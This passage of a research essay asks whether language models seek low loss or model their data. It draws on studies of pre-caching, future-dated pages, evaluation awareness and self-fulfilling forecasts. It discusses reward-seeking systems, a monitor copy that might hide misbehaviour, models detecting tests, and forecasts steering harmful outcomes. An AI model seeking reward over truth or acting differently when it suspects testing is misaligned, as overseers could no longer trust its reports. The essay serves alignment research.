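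The part that predicts the first item does not have this double role. Even if a first item of 0 always made the second easy to predict, training would not push this part to predict 0 more often, because the last part receives the true first item.

In the commenter's other example, the first item is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and the second is the eleventh, 89. A network could output 55.0000000000034 for the first item, hiding the ninth number, 34, in the decimals so that it only had to add 34 and 55 to predict the second. Training doesn't reward this either, and would remove the extra digits because they make the first prediction less accurate.

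In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) measured how much models prepare for later tokens. They distinguish two explanations. In "pre-caching", a model computes features that are useless for the current token because they will help with later ones. In "breadcrumbs", the features that help most with the current token also happen to help later. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, blocking the gradient from the loss at each position to the network's internal states at earlier positions. A myopic model can still read those earlier states, but training no longer shapes them for later use.

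The first test was an artificial task in which it helps to compute values before they are needed. Each position contains a random number, and the target is sometimes that number and sometimes a sum of sines of the ten previous numbers. When the sum was the target 30 percent of the time, an ordinary two-layer transformer had a scaled error of 0.003, while the myopic version had 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model had computed each sine in advance.

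Ordinary language showed a much smaller effect. With a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture, the normal model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and a model with no access to earlier positions' states 5.33. Wu and his co-authors also trained a model that took its earlier states from the finished normal model and optimized only the current prediction. It reached 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raised the normal model's loss on the current prediction by only about 0.02 nats. Pre-caching mattered more in larger models, up to the 2.8 billion parameters they tested.

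Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories (3.29 for myopic models against 2.53 for normal ones). The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because Rofin and colleagues used different data and also blocked updates to some attention weights that later losses could still change in Wu and colleagues' training. Both kinds of model still captured simple grammar, representing parts of speech about equally well. In the larger Gemma 2, the features that most affected later predictions were less useful than others for decoding future tokens, which Rofin and colleagues take as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

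A data-modeler and a loss-seeker still make the same predictions when the network pre-caches. Pre-caching changes the network's internal states and may make its estimate of the current token slightly worse, but a data-modeler still outputs that estimate, and a loss-seeker with the same estimate can't expect a lower loss from any other output. Pre-caching prepares the network for later tokens, but it can't make the text itself easier to predict, because the text is the same whatever the network computes.

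Sometimes a model has to work out a later word to predict the next one. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen-3 models unfinished sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to write "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model usually got this right, while the smallest models always chose "a". Hanna and Ameisen found internal features that represented "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching these features off made correct uses of "an" less likely, and strengthening them helped models that had failed.

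They call this backward planning, since the expected noun determines the words that lead up to it. A data-modeler and a loss-seeker both need this calculation to estimate the text, though it may sound like choosing an early output for the sake of a later one. If the text is 80 percent likely to continue with "an accountant", the probability of "an" must be at least 0.8.

Evidence for planning over longer distances is weaker. Hanna and Ameisen saw little backward planning when the same models completed rhyming couplets. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion hold information about the next line at the line break, but still rely on the last word before the break. Larger models may plan further ahead, but finding a plan would not show that a model seeks low loss.

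### Wrong text and imperfect models

Some training text is false. If a sentence about bats continues with "blind" 70 percent of the time in the data, both predictors should give "blind" a probability of 0.7, even if they have learned that bats can see. The data-modeler does this because it estimates what the writers wrote, and the loss-seeker because correcting them would raise its expected loss. The same applies to biased text. A system that reported the truth about bats would be a third kind of predictor, identifiable by its higher loss on such sentences.

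A more serious objection is that no real model reaches the minimum loss. Small departures from the best prediction barely raise the loss. For example, reporting 0.68 instead of 0.7 for "rain" adds less than 0.001 nats. So even a network trained close to the minimum could make predictions that differ slightly from its beliefs, and a loss-seeker's small errors could differ from a data-modeler's.

Two models with near-minimal loss can differ only slightly on common text. If a model's average loss is 0.01 nats above the minimum, Pinsker's inequality implies that the share of probability it puts on the wrong tokens is at most about 0.07 on average. Two such models differ from each other by at most about 0.14. They can differ far more in rare contexts, because an error of 5 nats in a context that appears once in a million tokens adds only 0.000005 nats to a model's average loss.

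Training can also end far above the minimum loss. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple task in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model must write down the one that ends at a given goal. The first step is hard because the model has to look ahead to the goal or trace the path back from it. Every later step is easy under teacher forcing, because the model sees the correct previous point and only has to look up the next one. They argue that the model learns this shortcut, which leaves too little training signal to teach it the first step. A transformer and Mamba, which has a different architecture, both failed on new examples of the same kind, although the task has a straightforward solution.

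Seeking a low loss wouldn't help a loss-seeker that hadn't learned to find the path. If it couldn't tell which of two paths was right, it would report 0.5 for each, and so would a data-modeler with the same knowledge. The two therefore make the same predictions even when their knowledge is poor. Poor calculation could make their predictions differ, because the proof assumes that a loss-seeker finds the best report, and a bad search might miss it even with good beliefs. The resulting errors would be evidence of loss-seeking only if one could say in advance how they would differ from a data-modeler's errors. That may be hard, because training corrects large and frequent errors of either kind.

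### Equal loss, different behavior elsewhere

The proof does not cover text that never occurs in the data. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, describe this as an identifiability problem, meaning that even unlimited data cannot determine how a model responds to a prompt with zero probability under the data distribution.

Reizinger and colleagues trained a transformer on strings of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s, such as "aabb". These strings obey two rules: the numbers match, and no *a* comes after a *b*. A prompt such as "abaa" already breaks the second rule, so no training string begins this way. The model still continued such prompts so that the numbers matched in 43.7 percent of cases. The researchers then trained two more models, adding a loss term that encouraged matching numbers on these prompts in one model and discouraged it in the other.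 All three models reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often they made the numbers match on these prompts.

Web text is so varied that few prompts are impossible, but a weaker version of the result covers prompts that are very rare. Reizinger and colleagues consider a data distribution that supports in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. They prove that another distribution can be arbitrarily close to it and still not support in-context learning. This second distribution matches the original except after certain long prompts, where it swaps the two most likely answers. Longer prompts are rarer, so the increase in average loss shrinks toward zero as the prompts get longer.

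Models can also differ internally while making the same predictions. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) compared models that predict hidden words in sentences from an artificial grammar. They tested how well the models' internal representations supported a new classification task. A normally trained model had a loss of 3.204 and scored 49.2 percent. One trained with an extra objective designed to hurt later performance had almost the same loss, 3.206, but scored 42.3 percent. A simulated lookup table that gave the exact probabilities had the lowest loss, 3.196, and the lowest score, 39.7 percent. Two models that agree on all their pretraining text might therefore respond differently to the same post-training.

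Given these results, a loss-seeker and a data-modeler could make the same predictions on the training text and different ones elsewhere. But the models in the experiments also differed elsewhere, and nothing suggests that any of them represented its loss. Strange behavior on an unfamiliar prompt is therefore poor evidence of loss-seeking. A useful test has to deliberately break one of the four conditions and check whether the output moves in the direction that would lower the loss.

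## Deployment, when no loss is computed

When someone uses a language model, the next token usually doesn't exist yet. If the model is completing a half-written email, for example, there is no actual token *y* to put into the loss formula −ln *q*(*y*). A data-modeler can predict as before, but a loss-seeker's behavior now depends on what it counts as the loss.

### What could stand in for the loss

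Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* discusses the same problem for systems that seek reward in reinforcement learning. If such a system cares only about reward on its current task but believes there is none, the paper describes "genuine ambiguity" about what it will do. The system may act as though it were in training. Developers may also keep training it during deployment, in which case there is a reward. For a predictor, this suggests three readings of "low loss".

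On the simplest reading, the system treats every prompt as training text, like the cross-entropy minimizer that Hubinger and his co-authors describe. It could do this out of habit, without believing that it is in training.

A more calculating system would assign some probability *c* to being in training, where a program will compute its loss, and would count the loss as zero otherwise.

The system might instead count a later evaluation as its loss. For example, developers may store today's conversations and train the next model on them, or someone may check a forecast once the outcome is known. The later procedure then determines which token is correct, and the system has to guess which one that will be. If the stored text includes the system's own tokens, its outputs also help determine the correct token, so the proof's second condition fails.

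If a loss-seeker is certain that nobody will ever score its output, every output has an expected loss of zero. We then can't use the definition of a loss-seeker to predict what it will do.

### Why doubt alone changes nothing

A loss-seeker that suspects nobody is scoring it still has reason to report what it believes, as long as it thinks it might be in training. If *L*(*q*) is the expected loss in training from reporting *q*, a system that gives training a probability of *c* minimizes *c* × *L*(*q*). Multiplying by a positive number does not change which *q* is best. In the earlier weather report, the predictor gave rain a probability of 0.7. Reporting 0.7 had an expected loss of 0.611, and reporting 0.9 had 0.765. With a one percent chance of being in training, these become 0.00611 and 0.00765, so 0.7 is still the better report.

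This makes it hard to learn anything by telling a model that no loss is being computed. Redwood Research describes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a system control over its own training in an isolated container and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum, but admits that the system may well distrust the offer. Very little distrust is enough to spoil the simpler test of telling a predictor that "nobody is scoring this". If a loss-seeker still assigns a one in a million chance to being in training, its best output is exactly the same as before, so an experimenter who finds no change has learned nothing about the predictor's motive.

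Redwood Research reasons similarly about a reward-seeking model that monitors another copy of itself. Redwood expects the monitor to report misbehavior, because the case might become a training example and the monitor gains nothing by not reporting it.

The argument requires low loss to be the system's only aim. Suppose a system also values saying 0.9 as much as avoiding 0.01 nats of loss. If it is sure it is in training, the extra loss of 0.154 nats from saying 0.9 instead of 0.7 outweighs that, so it reports 0.7. If it thinks there is only a one percent chance that it is in training, the expected extra loss is about 0.0015 nats, so it reports 0.9. A model whose predictions get worse when it comes to think that nobody is scoring them therefore probably has some other aim, like the paperclip model discussed earlier, because a pure loss-seeker would not change its predictions.

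The argument also requires that the chance of being in training not depend on which token comes next. Write *s*(*y*) for the probability that the text comes from training if its next token is *y*. The expected loss is now

−Σ *p*(*y*) *s*(*y*) ln *q*(*y*),

which is lowest when *q*(*y*) is proportional to *p*(*y*) × *s*(*y*). By Bayes' rule, this is the probability of *y* given that the text comes from training. The calculation is the same as for the triple penalty on "hob", with *s*(*y*) in place of the factor of three. If *s*(*y*) is the same for every token, it cancels out and the loss-seeker reports its ordinary belief. To see any difference, one needs a text whose likely continuation depends on whether it comes from the training corpus.

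### A page dated after the training data ends

Most text isn't useful for this. A recipe for onion soup, for example, continues in much the same way whether it comes from the corpus or from a user. A news page dated after the corpus ends, like the March 2031 article mentioned earlier, is more promising.

Suppose that a model's training data ends in December 2025, and that the 2031 article begins "The central bank raised interest rates on Tuesday, citing". In real news, the next word is "inflation" with probability 0.5. In fiction it is 0.1, since a novelist who sets a scene in 2031 usually has something stranger in mind. In the corpus, all pages with such dates are fiction. In deployment, 80 percent of them are real news, because by then it is 2031 and people are pasting in the morning's articles. The probability of "inflation" across the pages that users submit is therefore

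0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.42.

Different predictors that know all of this would give the following answers:

| Predictor | Probability of "inflation" |
|---|---|
| Loss-seeker that assumes it is in training | 0.10 |
| Loss-seeker that sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in training and expects no score otherwise | 0.10 |
| Loss-seeker that knows it is in deployment and expects a later check against the real page | 0.42 |
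| Data-modeler whose data source is the corpus | 0.10 |
| Data-modeler whose data source extends past the cutoff | 0.42 |

The date is strong evidence of deployment, so the loss-seeker in the second row assigns a probability close to 1 to the page coming from a user, in which case it is probably real news. It still continues the page as fiction, because a wrong prediction increases its loss only if the page comes from the corpus, where the page would be fiction.

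Both a loss-seeker and a data-modeler whose source is the corpus could output 0.10 when their actual estimate is 0.42. Even if the data-modeler has learned that users' pages from 2031 are mostly real, it may still estimate what the corpus would contain. A loss-seeker can also output 0.42 if it expects a later check. The test therefore measures which text the system takes as its target much more than why it predicts that text.

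Developers could also change how a model treats a page with a future date, whether the model seeks low loss or models its data. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on documents in order of date, so that the model always predicts text later than what it has seen. A page dated after all its training data would then look like the next training document. A data-modeler should treat that page as probable news, and so should a loss-seeker that assumes it is in training. The researchers also suggest marking each training document with its true date and web address, so that a user could ask for a page from a reliable site on a future date.

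Even an ordinary model's training data may extend past the point where it seems to end. Hubinger and his co-authors point out that developers might pretrain a model on text from 2021 and then fine-tune it on text from 2022. A page from 2022 would then be both real news and training text, so the argument for answering 0.10 would no longer work.

### What models do with later dates

Hubinger and his co-authors tested language models on future-dated text, in tests they describe as anecdotal and preliminary. GPT-3.5 tended to write like someone living at the time of the test, even when they told it to do otherwise. For instance, it used "today" to mean the actual present rather than the future date in the prompt. They also asked OpenAI's text-davinci-002 whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected excerpts dated after 2022 that it had accepted with earlier dates, including some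 with no other clue to when they were written.

The results were inconsistent. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections in years that had none, and one on snow in New York in July. Hubinger and his co-authors "weakly" believed that GPT-3.5 took text about the future to be fiction, and said this needed more study. They had dropped a future-dated example from their work because they were no longer sure the effect was real. I would not put more weight on these tests than they did, also because the models were fine-tuned.

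A similar pattern turned up in a far stronger model in February 2026. The forum post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* (2026) quotes the visible reasoning of Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on questions about current events. The model had search results from 2026, and its reasoning described them as "alternate reality or satire", or as speculation about language models that did not exist yet. On one question, it suspected that someone was testing how it handled material about the future. It still nearly always reached a reasonable answer, and in one trace it planned to treat the results as current reality despite its suspicions. These are one user's examples from a model with extensive post-training, but they show that a model can doubt a page and still go along with it, so a tester who looked only at the answers would have missed the doubt.

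*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured more systematically which year base models treat as the present. It gave models fragments such as "In 1960 there" and compared the probability of "was" and "were" with that of "is", "are" and "will". It took the first year for which the past tense was less likely as the model's implied present. Across 13 base models, this year was on average only about 10 months from the end of the pretraining data.

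A predictor that took its text to come from 2031 should keep using the past tense for years well after its cutoff. These models switched close to the cutoff, as expected if their data source is the corpus. But the switch doesn't require any view about the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues also counted how often each tense followed "In [year] there" in samples of the training data for OLMo 2, an open model pretrained in two stages. The counts alone put the switch at 2020 in the first stage and 2024 in the second. In the two OLMo 2 models they tested, the switch also came later after the second stage, moving from 2021 and 2022 to 2023 and 2024. A loss-seeker that assumes it is in training would also match these counts.

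Asking a base model for the year is unreliable. The smaller OLMo 2 model's answers varied with the wording, with a standard deviation of 15 years over ten prompts. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, its answer was always 2023. Van Adrichem and colleagues then gave fine-tuned versions instructions that set the current year to each year from 1900 to 2250. The version trained to read the year from its instructions named the right one 94.6 percent of the time, but its verb tenses switched at the right year in only 1.7 percent of cases. Among the other recent models they tried, the best result for tense was 53.3 percent, from a model that named the year correctly every time.

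So a model can state that it is 2031 and still predict words as if it were 2023. Anyone who announces the date in the prompt of a future-dated test has to check that the announcement changed the model's predictions, because the model's statement about the date doesn't prove it did.

Models are also unreliable about where their training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) compares the cutoffs that companies publish with those that their models give. Claude 3 Opus gave 2021, while Anthropic's published cutoff was August 2023. Claude Sonnet 4 gave April 2024, while the published cutoff was January 2025. A page dated between the two cutoffs is ordinary training text, but the model may treat it as text from the future. The test page should therefore be dated well after both.

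A model can predict later text poorly just because its training data never mentioned the people in it, without taking the text for fiction. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) presents a model of classical Chinese whose training text stops at 1840, and tests it on annals that historians compiled later. Relative to a modern model's, its loss per character was about 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For four general models without a cutoff, the ratio was between 0.99 and 1.01. For other models of older text, it was 1.09 to 1.20 whether or not their data stopped at 1840, so the cutoff doesn't account for all of the increase.

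Historical models would still be a good place to try the future-dated test. There are many real newspapers from the decades after 1913, and a model whose data ends in that year should have seen such dates mostly in fiction and forecasts. But later text is hard to keep out of the corpus, and even a few hundred real pages from the 1920s could change what a model predicts after a 1920s date. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) uses questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 to look for leaks, since a model that correctly answers a question about an event after its cutoff has probably seen later text. A correct answer about an earlier event can also come from a leak, if the corpus contains a modern account of that event.

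### Recognizing an evaluation

A text can carry clues to its source besides its date. In 2025, Joe Needham and co-authors tested whether models can tell an evaluation from ordinary use. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models whether each came from an evaluation or from deployment. The team measured AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation transcript as more evaluation-like than a randomly chosen deployment one. Guessing gives 0.5. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of models working as agents.

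Li and colleagues updated the test, using 12 models to judge 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from deployment. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family of models, the newest did best. The 0.89 isn't directly comparable with the earlier 0.83, because the transcripts and questions were different. Needham and his co-authors asked every model the same five questions, which they had chosen because they worked well for GPT-4.1, whereas Li and colleagues chose the best questions for each judge.

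Some of this skill has little to do with knowing about tests. Li and colleagues had six models rate how much deployment transcripts from all six resembled an evaluation. Which model wrote a transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in the ratings. It should have explained none, since every transcript came from deployment. All the judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the least like an evaluation, and most of the effect came from writing style.

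The question may also suggest to the model that it is being evaluated. If that raises all ratings equally, AUROC stays the same, but it may raise them more for ambiguous transcripts. Li and colleagues measure only what a model can do when asked, not whether it considers evaluation without being asked or whether doing so affects its behavior.

These results don't carry over easily to base models. The best-scoring judges are assistants with extensive post-training, which can itself encourage models to think about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced such thoughts in 20 percent of cases early in training and 80 percent later. They also cite a finding that OpenAI's o3 began to reason about how it was being assessed through reinforcement learning on capabilities alone.

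A base model probably has some of the same ability, because the web contains exam papers, benchmark questions and chat logs, and telling them apart helps to predict how each continues. Recognizing a benchmark is different from recognizing pretraining, though, because a benchmark run produces a score for the developers and usually changes no parameters. During pretraining, the network processes only training documents, so it can't learn to distinguish training from deployment by comparing the two. It would have to infer the difference from what it has read about language models and from clues such as a date.

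Even if a model recognized a benchmark, that would not reveal its motive. Suppose a base model answers a multiple-choice question confidently when it is formatted like a well-known benchmark, but more vaguely when it comes up in a chat. A data-modeler would do this because benchmark questions on the web often come with an answer key, while people in chats ramble. A loss-seeker would do it too, because it would expect the training text to include the answer key.

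## Predictions that change what they predict

The proof's second condition is that the output does not affect what comes next. A forecast of a bank run can break this condition by starting the run. A forecast can also make itself false. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a side road, drivers switch to that road and fill it up.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts that in 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern thought economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome is a number between 0 and 1 and depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

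The theory of scoring rules mostly assumed that forecasts don't affect the events they predict. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that explicitly assumes neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event.

### Stable and optimal predictions

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, gave the problem its current mathematical form. Write *θ* for a model's parameters and *D*(*θ*) for the distribution of data that results once people use the model. The performative risk is the model's expected loss on the data it brings about:

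PR(*θ*) = E[loss of *θ* on *Z*], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that this model brings about. Retraining a stable model on that data would leave it unchanged.

In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance that a coin lands heads depends partly on the model's own prediction. Suppose that, for some coins, the model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + *θ*, and the true chance is then 0.7 + 0.2*θ*. The stable model has *θ* = 0.25 and predicts 0.75, which matches the true chance. The optimal model under squared error has *θ* = 0.333 and predicts 0.833, although the true chance is only 0.767. Its expected loss is still lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188 for the stable model, because its exaggerated prediction makes the coin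 more predictable.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two ways to get a low performative risk. If *φ* is the model now in use, then

PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))].

The first term is the new model's loss on the current data, and lowering it is ordinary learning. The bracketed term is the change in loss from moving the data, which they call steering. The equation is true by definition, but it shows that we cannot tell from the loss alone how a model achieved a low loss after deployment.

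Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) add in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that stability is much easier to check than optimality. Checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it produced, but checking whether it is optimal also requires knowing what data every other model would have produced. A tester looking at forecasts about real banks therefore usually can't tell whether a different forecast would have had a lower loss. In an invented case, the tester can specify how the outcome responds to every forecast.

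### A worked case

Suppose a bank has a 0.3 chance of failing by Friday if nobody publishes a forecast. If someone publishes a probability of failure *q*, the chance becomes 0.1 + 0.8*q*, because depositors read the forecast. The loss is logarithmic, as in pretraining.

A consequence-blind data-modeler, which chooses its output without regard to the output's effects, reports 0.3. A data-modeler that allows for its influence reports 0.5, the solution of *q* = 0.1 + 0.8*q*, because that forecast will still be right after publication. A loss-seeker with an accurate model of how depositors respond chooses *q* to minimize expected loss, which is lowest at two values, about 0.037 and 0.963.

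The table applies the split between learning and steering to these forecasts, starting from the unpublished chance of 0.3.

| Predictor | Forecast | Chance of failure afterwards | Loss if the chance had stayed at 0.3 | Change from steering | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence-blind data-modeler | 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.611 | +0.034 | 0.645 |
| Data-modeler that allows for its influence | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
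| Loss-seeker, low forecast | 0.037 | 0.13 | 1.015 | −0.555 | 0.460 |
| Loss-seeker, high forecast | 0.963 | 0.87 | 2.319 | −1.859 | 0.460 |

The forecast of 0.5 is exactly right, yet it has the highest expected loss of any forecast between about 0.001 and 0.999. The loss-seeker's two forecasts are each wrong by about nine percentage points. As in the earlier proof, expected loss is the entropy of the outcome plus a penalty for misreporting. For the loss-seeker, the entropy is 0.385 and the penalty is 0.075, for a total of 0.460. The forecast of 0.5 has no penalty, but its entropy is 0.693 because the bank is as likely to fail as to survive. The loss-seeker's two forecasts, one that tends to save the bank and one that tends to ruin it, have the same expected loss because they make Friday's news equally easy to predict.

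A change from 0.3 to 0.5 after publication would not be a sign of loss-seeking. Both numbers come from modeling the data, and neither calculation uses the loss. They differ in whether the system's estimate accounts for people having read its forecast. A data-modeler that accounts for its influence even ends up with a higher loss than one that ignores it.

Sometimes more than one forecast would be accurate once published. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) calls such forecasts fixed points and describes a bank for which 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all fixed points. The definition of a data-modeler doesn't determine which of the three it would report. A system that sought low loss but had to be accurate would choose 0.1 or 0.9, with an expected loss of 0.325, over 0.6, with 0.673. If a predictor consistently picked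 the more certain of several accurate forecasts, that would be some evidence of loss-seeking.

Self-defeating forecasts are less useful for telling the predictors apart. If a regulator rescued banks that forecasters expected to fail, the chance of failure might be 0.9 − 0.8*q*, and a confident forecast would make itself wrong. A loss-seeker and a data-modeler that allows for its own influence would both report 0.5.

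### Why another proper scoring rule does not help

The logarithmic loss is strictly proper, so a badly chosen scoring rule doesn't explain the loss-seeker's forecast of 0.037. Squared error is also strictly proper, and in the same case its expected value is lowest for a forecast of exactly 0 or 1, after which the bank fails with probability 0.1 or 0.9. Under the logarithmic loss, the loss-seeker stops slightly short of certainty only because a certain forecast that proved wrong would incur infinite loss.

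Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases in which only one forecast would come true but a different forecast has a better expected score. This happens even when the outcome shifts less than the forecast, as with the depositors, who move only 0.8 points for every point in the forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how outcomes respond, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, because a small departure from an accurate forecast adds almost no penalty for inaccuracy but usually makes the outcome noticeably more or less predictable.

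With only two outcomes, one can design a scoring rule that makes the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to accurate. But the penalties must vary enormously, and an error near 2/3 might be penalized exponentially more than the same error near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can do this for every response of a given strength. Language models choose among tens of thousands of tokens, so the two-outcome exception is of little use for them.

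The errors were substantial in simulations. Oesterheld and colleagues generated 1,000 random ways for five outcomes to respond to a forecast, and for each one searched for the best forecast under a quadratic score. They stopped 52 runs that took longer than two minutes. In the other 948, the distance between the best forecast and the probabilities it caused averaged 0.100. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) also found that strictly proper rules can reward manipulation, and constructed a simple class of rules for two outcomes that removes this incentive in a model with audits.

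Oesterheld and colleagues suggest changing how the forecast is optimized rather than changing the rule. A training procedure can hold the outcome's probabilities fixed while it improves the forecast, then observe the new probabilities and repeat. If this process converges, it reaches an accurate forecast. Which one it reaches depends on where it started, not on how predictable that forecast makes the world. Ordinary retraining works this way. If developers retrained the blind forecaster after each publication, its forecast would go from 0.3 to 0.34, then to 0.372, and would reach about 0.479 after ten rounds, while its expected loss rose toward 0.693.

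### What past text rewards

None of this determines how a model trained on old text will behave once people read its forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues point out that the model's predictions never influenced its training data, so training gave it no reason to account for their influence. But the data also contain no case in which its prediction would be expected to change the world and didn't, so training gave it no reason to ignore that influence either.

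A model may still know a lot about self-fulfilling forecasts. Some analysts' warnings have started bank runs, and a model has to learn how depositors responded in order to predict financial news well. It could learn the relation 0.1 + 0.8*q* as a fact about other people's forecasts. Whether it would substitute its own output for *q* depends on how it generalizes, which the training loss doesn't determine. Pretraining on human text can therefore be consequence-blind, as *How LLMs are and are not myopic* describes it, without producing a consequence-blind model.

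Hubinger and his co-authors describe several ways a model might account for its own influence. It might follow the loop of predictions about predictions for a few steps and then stop, start from a guess about its own output, or solve for a self-consistent forecast. Even a system that optimizes only the accuracy of its current prediction would favor a forecast whose outcome is nearly certain once people have read it. This worries the researchers because harmful outcomes, such as people dying, can make the world easier to predict.

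Consequence-blindness is hard to define precisely, since an output can affect the accuracy of predictions in many ways. People may react to it, or other AI systems may predict it and act on their prediction. Answers can also change what people ask next, making later predictions easier or harder without making any single one come true. A model could ignore one of these effects and exploit another.

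A self-fulfilling forecast does not imply any aim either. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) give a hypothetical example in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. A hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients near the end of life, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumor growth rate. It then treats only patients with slow-growing tumors, who have the better prognosis. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn treatment from the patients it would have helped. Those patients die sooner, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors even better than before.

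A model like this may be a formula with one input. It steers in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's sense, because using it shifts the data in a way that may lower its loss, but it would make the same predictions if they had no effect on the data. To detect loss-seeking, one has to vary how the forecast affects the outcome and see whether the forecast changes.

### When the model writes the text it predicts

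Generating text from a language model is an extreme case of the same problem. The program draws the next token from the model's output probabilities *q*. In the notation of the bank example, the chance of each token is then *q*, so any probabilities the model outputs are correct.

A loss-seeker that counts the drawn token as the actual one can therefore get a loss of zero by assigning all its probability to any single token. A system that seeks accuracy over a long run would also pick tokens that lead to text with easy continuations, like the boilerplate in the earlier example. A data-modeler whose source is human writing would keep estimating what people write.

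The commenter's three-part network, described earlier, helps show what kind of training would reward steering. Its last part predicts the second item from a summary of the input and the true first item. Suppose training gave that part the network's own first prediction instead. Training still wouldn't push the part that makes this prediction to help the last part, as long as only the loss on the first item adjusts it. But both losses adjust the summary, so training could now shape the summary to make the first prediction carry information that the last part needs. Blocking the second loss's gradient through the first prediction would remove this pressure.

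Even then, the network could not make the second item easier to predict if that item came from a fixed dataset. The second item would have to depend on the first output, as it does when developers have the network generate a passage and score it as a whole. This often happens in post-training but never in ordinary pretraining.

Murphy and Megan looked for such steering in 2022. They asked models to choose at random between two answers, labeled A and B, one toxic and one helpful. The letters are harmless, so they reasoned that a model avoiding the toxic answer's letter might be looking ahead to the text that would follow it. Across 1,088 prompts, four base GPT-3 models gave the two letters nearly equal probability on average. Three of the four corresponding InstructGPT models, which had extra training on good responses, gave clearly more probability to the helpful answer's letter.

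Murphy and Megan later recognized that this does not show that the models look ahead. A model could have learned to avoid the letter just because it appears next to toxic text in the prompt. They also warned that their error estimates were probably too small, because all the prompts came from about 32 pairs of answers and 25 templates. The near-zero result for the base models is weak evidence for or against loss-seeking, since a toxic sentence isn't obviously easier to predict than a polite one.

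They proposed a more relevant test for base models. Suppose the word "this" appears 10,000 times in the training text, and just one of those times it comes before an odd string of symbols and then a long run of the letter "a". A base model that estimates its data should give the string a probability of about 1 in 10,000 after "this", while one that steers toward easily predicted text should give it more, because everything after the string is nearly certain.

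One inflated probability could be an ordinary error, because a model can be badly wrong about rare cases without much effect on its average loss, as the section on fixed text explained. The experimenter should therefore compare many rare tokens that lead to easy text with equally rare tokens that lead to hard text. Steering would raise only the probabilities of the tokens that lead to easy text. The model must also treat its output as part of the later text, because a model that seeks long-run accuracy but assumes teacher forcing has no reason to steer.

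If a base model steered its text toward easier predictions, the entropy of its predictions should fall over a long generated passage. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) found that entropy instead rose as the passage went on, both in GPT-2 and in an LSTM, an older kind of network. In a well-calibrated model, it would have stayed level.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) confirms that the entropy per step is stable for human text and rises for text that models generate. On two of its datasets, WikiText and WritingPrompts, the entropy rose at similar rates in larger and smaller models. The usual explanation is that errors accumulate, because an odd word makes the context slightly odder and the model less sure how to continue. Even a model close to the true distribution can drift. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning*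 (2026) derives an upper limit on the mismatch, which increases with the length of the text. For an error of 0.001, a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a passage of 1,000 tokens, the limit is about 1.4 times the largest entropy the passage could have, so it doesn't rule out any amount of drift.

Rising entropy is evidence against strong steering toward predictable text in these base models. Weak steering could still exist if accumulating errors raised entropy more than the steering lowered it. Falling entropy would not prove steering either. In the same 2025 paper, instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 had lower entropy than the base models but higher loss on real text. Lowering the sampling temperature, which favors likely tokens, also reduced entropy and increased loss, without changing the network.

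### Retraining on a model's own text

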